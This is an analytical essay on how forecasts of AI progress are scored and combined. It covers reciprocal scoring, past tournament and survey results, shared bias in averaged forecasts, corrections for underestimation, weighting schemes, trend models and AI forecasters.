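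Metaculus averages scores over time because it wants forecasts that are always up to date. It considers one-off scoring suitable when everyone forecasts at once, as in a survey round. A time average rewards frequent updating as well as good judgement, so an aggregation rule applied to forecasts from a website that updates daily will beat the same rule applied to an annual survey. To compare two rules, an analyst should give both the same forecasts, or score them only on the dates of the survey rounds.

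The average must also run over the planned life of the question, not just the days it was open. Suppose a question can stay open for four years, and the milestone will arrive either at the end of the first year, with probability 0.2, or never. If it arrives, the first-year forecast makes up the whole average. If it doesn't, that forecast makes up only a quarter. A forecaster who reports p then expects the first year to cost her

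0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p²/4,

which is smallest at p = 0.5. She does best to report 0.5 when she believes 0.2. Dividing by four years in both cases makes honesty the best policy again.

Hassoun and colleagues point out that even with a proper score, honest reporting is no longer optimal if only the overall winner gets a reward. A forecaster who needs to finish first has a reason to take extreme positions and hope to be lucky.

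### Scores that need no outcome

Reciprocal scoring can score forecasts of a distant milestone before its outcome is known. It rewards a group according to how close its median forecast is to that of another group answering the same question. If each group expects the other to try hard, the easiest way to predict the other's median may be to forecast the milestone as accurately as possible.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,284 people recruited online each made ten forecasts. Some had no incentive for accuracy, some faced a proper scoring rule, and some faced reciprocal scoring. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those made without an incentive. They were slightly less accurate than those under proper scoring, but the difference wasn't significant, and the two groups spent similar amounts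 of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. According to the paper, participants may have had more reason to be truthful than they would when predicting the forecasts of a group no more skilled than themselves. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well reciprocal scoring would work with two similar panels of AI experts.

With similar panels, the score may reward agreement. Suppose an expert has seen a test's unpublished results and believes 0.70, but expects the other panel, which hasn't seen them, to say 0.30. If she is scored by the squared difference between her forecast and the other panel's, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 0.70 and none for reporting 0.30. She therefore has a reason to withhold the evidence the analyst most needs. Both panels could also settle on a number they have read somewhere, such as the Metaculus median. According to Good Judgment,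 the AI model GPT-4.5 did something similar when it was shown market forecasts for 122 questions and submitted the identical number for 26 of them.

Scoring early forecasts against later ones is less prone to this problem. Suppose a forecast made in 2026 is scored by its squared distance from one made in 2030. If the later forecaster is coherent, shares the earlier one's prior and has all of her evidence, the two forecasts form a martingale. The earlier forecaster then expects the later forecast to equal her own on average, so she gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. But if the 2030 forecast comes from a panel that still shares the errors of 2026, she can score better by predicting those errors.

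Reciprocal scoring and the movement test are of little use for choosing an aggregator. Suppose two panels hold partly different evidence and both have a median of 0.60, but their combined evidence supports 0.72. An aggregator that extremizes to 0.72 would score worse than the plain median under reciprocal scoring, because each is compared with the other panel's median of 0.60. Any rule meant to be more accurate than a typical panel will score worse the further its forecasts are from that panel's. The movement test can't settle the choice either, since uninformative forecasts can pass it. Scoring without outcomes can encourage people to take distant questions seriously, but choosing between aggregators requires milestones that resolve.

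## How combined AI forecasts have done

Enough short-term questions about AI have resolved that we can see how ordinary aggregates perform. Most of the evidence comes from a 2022 tournament, a public survey about 2025 and the LEAP panel. All three mainly report medians, so they are better evidence about the simplest kind of aggregator than about minimax-regret rules or learned weights.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

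The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters went through four stages of deliberation, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

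By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them were about AI: three benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
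| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the benchmarks, each figure is presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. Over many independent questions, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50%, because outcomes would be as likely to fall above her median as below it. Both groups' averages were well below that. The Olympiad result is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters predicted the year AI would win, so the question could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI had already won.

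AI can now solve harder problems than the ones in these tests. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder mathematics problems, was 94% in September 2026. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, though checking the proof could take years.

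Although the experts did better on AI, the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Even the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts and superforecasters may have come out nearly even because the experts expected more technological change in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Green hydrogen, for example, cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

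The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. But there was only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the current trend.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Most of them had heard about it through a newsletter or social media, and they were unusually bullish. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas the AI Impacts respondents of December 2024 put the 50% mark at 2042. The survey included five benchmarks:

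| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The accuracy of the combined FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast of people who answered before the announcement. According to Epoch AI, that earlier median was about 30 points too low, and the median of later answers was about 10 points too high. The overall median was almost exactly right because it mixed outdated forecasts with forecasts from people who had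 overreacted to the news. An analyst who sensibly discarded the outdated answers would have been about 10 points too high.

Some respondents also gave intervals that they thought each had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The share that contained it ranged from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for SWE-Bench Verified. Across all 906 intervals, the share was about 77%, so respondents were only slightly overconfident on average. However, the intervals cover only seven outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence than they appear.

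The largest miss was on revenue, where the median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's combined annualised revenue was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old data for OpenAI, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. With the same forecast growth from the correct starting figure, the median would have been $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error.

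Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

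### LEAP's first results

In November and December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher.

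A reader of the report noted that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Several earlier models had solved one each, and between them they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, possibly for a different set of problems. The experts' forecast was too low on either figure, but the test is too small to show precisely by how much.

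AI also quickly caught up with the spring 2026 forecasts of the longest software task it could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR's benchmark stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which reached 3.1 hours. This exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left.

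According to Todd, most LEAP panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. Todd, who had joined the panel that August, put the probability at 7% by December 2027.

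### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd compares what several groups predicted with what AI had achieved by October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone would have forecast well by assuming that whatever a chief executive promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

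Some of the errors he lists are very large. In AI Impacts' December 2024 round, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, its forecasters, Lifland and colleagues, estimate that events have moved only 70 to 90% as quickly as they predicted.

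Todd's ranking is one author's judgement. He chose which forecasts to include, the groups did not all answer the same questions, and a chief executive's remark is harder to score than a probability for a fixed date. He was also one of the forecasters, though he judges his own record harshly, counting three of his five formal forecasts as within his stated intervals and two as much too slow.

The timing of the comparison matters more, because by October a forecast for the end of 2026 could have proved too low but not too high. Todd's list therefore has the same bias as a score that counts only the milestones already reached. Todd suspects that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies was too high, but it could not yet be settled. The same problem affects LEAP's questions about 2026. Epoch AI's review covers a complete year, and its results are more mixed.

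Still, the timing can't explain everything. The median forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue in 2025 were too low at the end of the full period, even though the forecasters expected AI to advance unusually fast.

### Why averaging leaves the error in place

The tournament's median was much better than a typical individual forecast, yet it was still far too low on AI. To see how both can be true, suppose each forecaster's error has two parts: b, which everyone shares, and an independent personal error with variance s². The expected squared error of the mean of n forecasts is

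b² + s²/n.

Suppose forecasts of a benchmark score are 12 points too low on average, and individual forecasts vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points. A single forecaster then has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 23 points. Averaging ten forecasts reduces the error to 13.6 points and averaging 400 reduces it to 12.0, but adding more forecasters can't reduce it below 12.

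More sophisticated pooling rules don't help, and some make the forecast worse. The experts gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. The mean is 5.5% and the log-odds pool is 4.5%. If an analyst assumes the groups' evidence is independent and uses a prior of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives 0.2%. This counts any mistake the groups share twice, just as it counts the copies of B's forecast as separate evidence.

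Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from forecasting researchers for why forecasters underestimated AI. The first is that the forecasters' methods are sound, and a single unlikely acceleration made many related forecasts look bad at once. In that case, future forecasts need no correction. The second is that good forecasters usually start from historical base rates and adjust them slightly, which works worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI with more computing power. If so, the same people will keep underestimating AI until they change their approach.

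### Correcting for past underestimates

Forecasts of AI progress on benchmarks have been fairly consistently too low. Open Philanthropy also concluded this when it analyzed an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. The obvious remedy is to assume that the error will continue and raise the forecasts accordingly.

The size of the error has been much less consistent, as the 2025 survey shows. The actual gains on its five benchmarks were on average about 1.2 times the gains that the median forecasts implied. Multiplying every forecast gain by 1.2 produces these corrected forecasts:

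| Benchmark | Median forecast | Corrected forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 95% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 67% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 67% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 48% | 40.7% |

The correction improves two forecasts and worsens three. The average miss on the four percentage scores stays at about 10 points, although the worst miss shrinks from 20 points to about 15. This is a weak result for a correction fitted to the same outcomes it is supposed to predict, and it would probably do worse on new ones.

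The size of the correction also depends on when the analyst calculates it. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged that the experts' forecasts had been "just right" overall. An analyst who relied on that record would have made no correction, just before forecasters in other studies badly underestimated AI. Using the record from 2022 to 2026 would instead lead to a large correction, perhaps just before progress slows.

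Someone who thinks a panel's past error is as likely to vanish as to continue can apply half the correction. Suppose the panel has been 12 points too low, and its next forecast will be between 0 and 12 points too low. Adding 6 points limits the error to 6, whereas adding either nothing or the full 12 could leave an error of 12. Like larger minimax arguments, this one depends on which outcomes it rules out. It assumes the next forecast won't be too high, in which case any upward correction would make it worse.

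### Giving more weight to those who were right

Median forecasts don't show that some forecasters expected the progress. In the 2025 survey, 70% of forecasters' 80% intervals for Cybench contained the outcome, although the median forecast was 20 points too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The institute wants to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions and see what they believe about other topics.

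The tournament's four AI results give a rough idea of how quickly learned weights would respond. If we score them as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' Brier scores total 2.33 and the superforecasters' 3.28. Starting from equal weights, Vovk's rule would then give the experts 87% of the weight. This estimate is rough because the institute measured the probabilities at the scores AI actually reached, not at thresholds fixed in advance. Even if the experts had received all of the weight, the aggregate for Olympiad gold would have been only 8.6%, because reweighting cannot move an aggregate beyond the best forecasts on the panel.

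Weighting forecasters by recent accuracy may also do little for forecasts of distant milestones. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the benchmark results about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away, differ crucially in how much they think benchmark scores mean. The tournament's organisers found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so weighting by recent accuracy would have moved those long-term forecasts very little.

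Todd says that after one fast period, an analyst would end up trusting the heads of AI companies, who have products to sell and investors to impress. Forecasters also change how they forecast. Todd says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated how quickly low benchmark scores can multiply. He thinks he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. If so, a weight based on his earlier record would penalize him for errors he no longer makes.

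A cautious version of this remedy uses separate weights for AI questions and shifts them only partway from equal. The tournament's experts deserve more weight on AI than they had at the start, but judging by the hydrogen and carbon capture questions, they don't deserve more on climate.

### Adding trend models

A trend model's forecast can differ from everyone's on the panel, because it extends measured data regardless of what forecasters find plausible. The tournament gives some reason to include one, since it did not show that the median of 169 people beat simple extrapolation. However, the model needs its own share of the weight, because adding it to a panel of 169 as one more forecaster would move the median by at most one place in the ranking.

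Choosing a model requires many of the judgements the model was supposed to replace. In early 2025, an analyst could have defended fitting a line either to the years before 2024 or to the faster period since. The faster line turned out to be right, but nobody knew that then. Lifland and colleagues estimate when AI will automate coding in three trend-based ways, and each author decides how much weight to give each one.

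A trend model based on sound ideas can also give a bad date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report compared the growth of computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, with several estimates of how much AGI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the current AI boom and finds that most of its assumptions have held up. Yet the report put AGI in the 2050s, which the article considers about twenty years too late. Cotra's own short-term forecasts have been excellent, and she came third out of 421 in the 2025 survey.

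An analyst who adds trend models should therefore include at least two, one fitted to the recent fast period and one to a longer history. Giving each a fixed share of the weight protects the aggregate if either trend continues. If she includes only the model fitted to the fast period, she is making the same assumption as someone who corrects the panel by its latest error.

### Adding AI forecasters

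AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on general questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically level with superforecasters, though the most recent superforecaster answers were from 2024. That September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time and two others finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems are also cheap and fast enough to forecast hundreds of milestones every week.

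Combining a few of the best AI forecasters has worked better than combining all of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasters with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. A team of the ten best AI forecasters scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a negligible difference, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below them. An analyst who wants AI systems on her panel should select a few with good records.

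AI systems have the same weakness as people when they forecast AI milestones. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The similarity is not surprising, because the AI systems learned from human writing and read the same news. Telling a system to assume that AI progress will be fast does not fix the problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that the system then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies.

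Adding AI forecasters reduces s²/n, the term for individual mistakes in the formula for the mean's error. With 400 people on the panel, that term was only 1 out of a total of 145, and the shared error made up the other 144.
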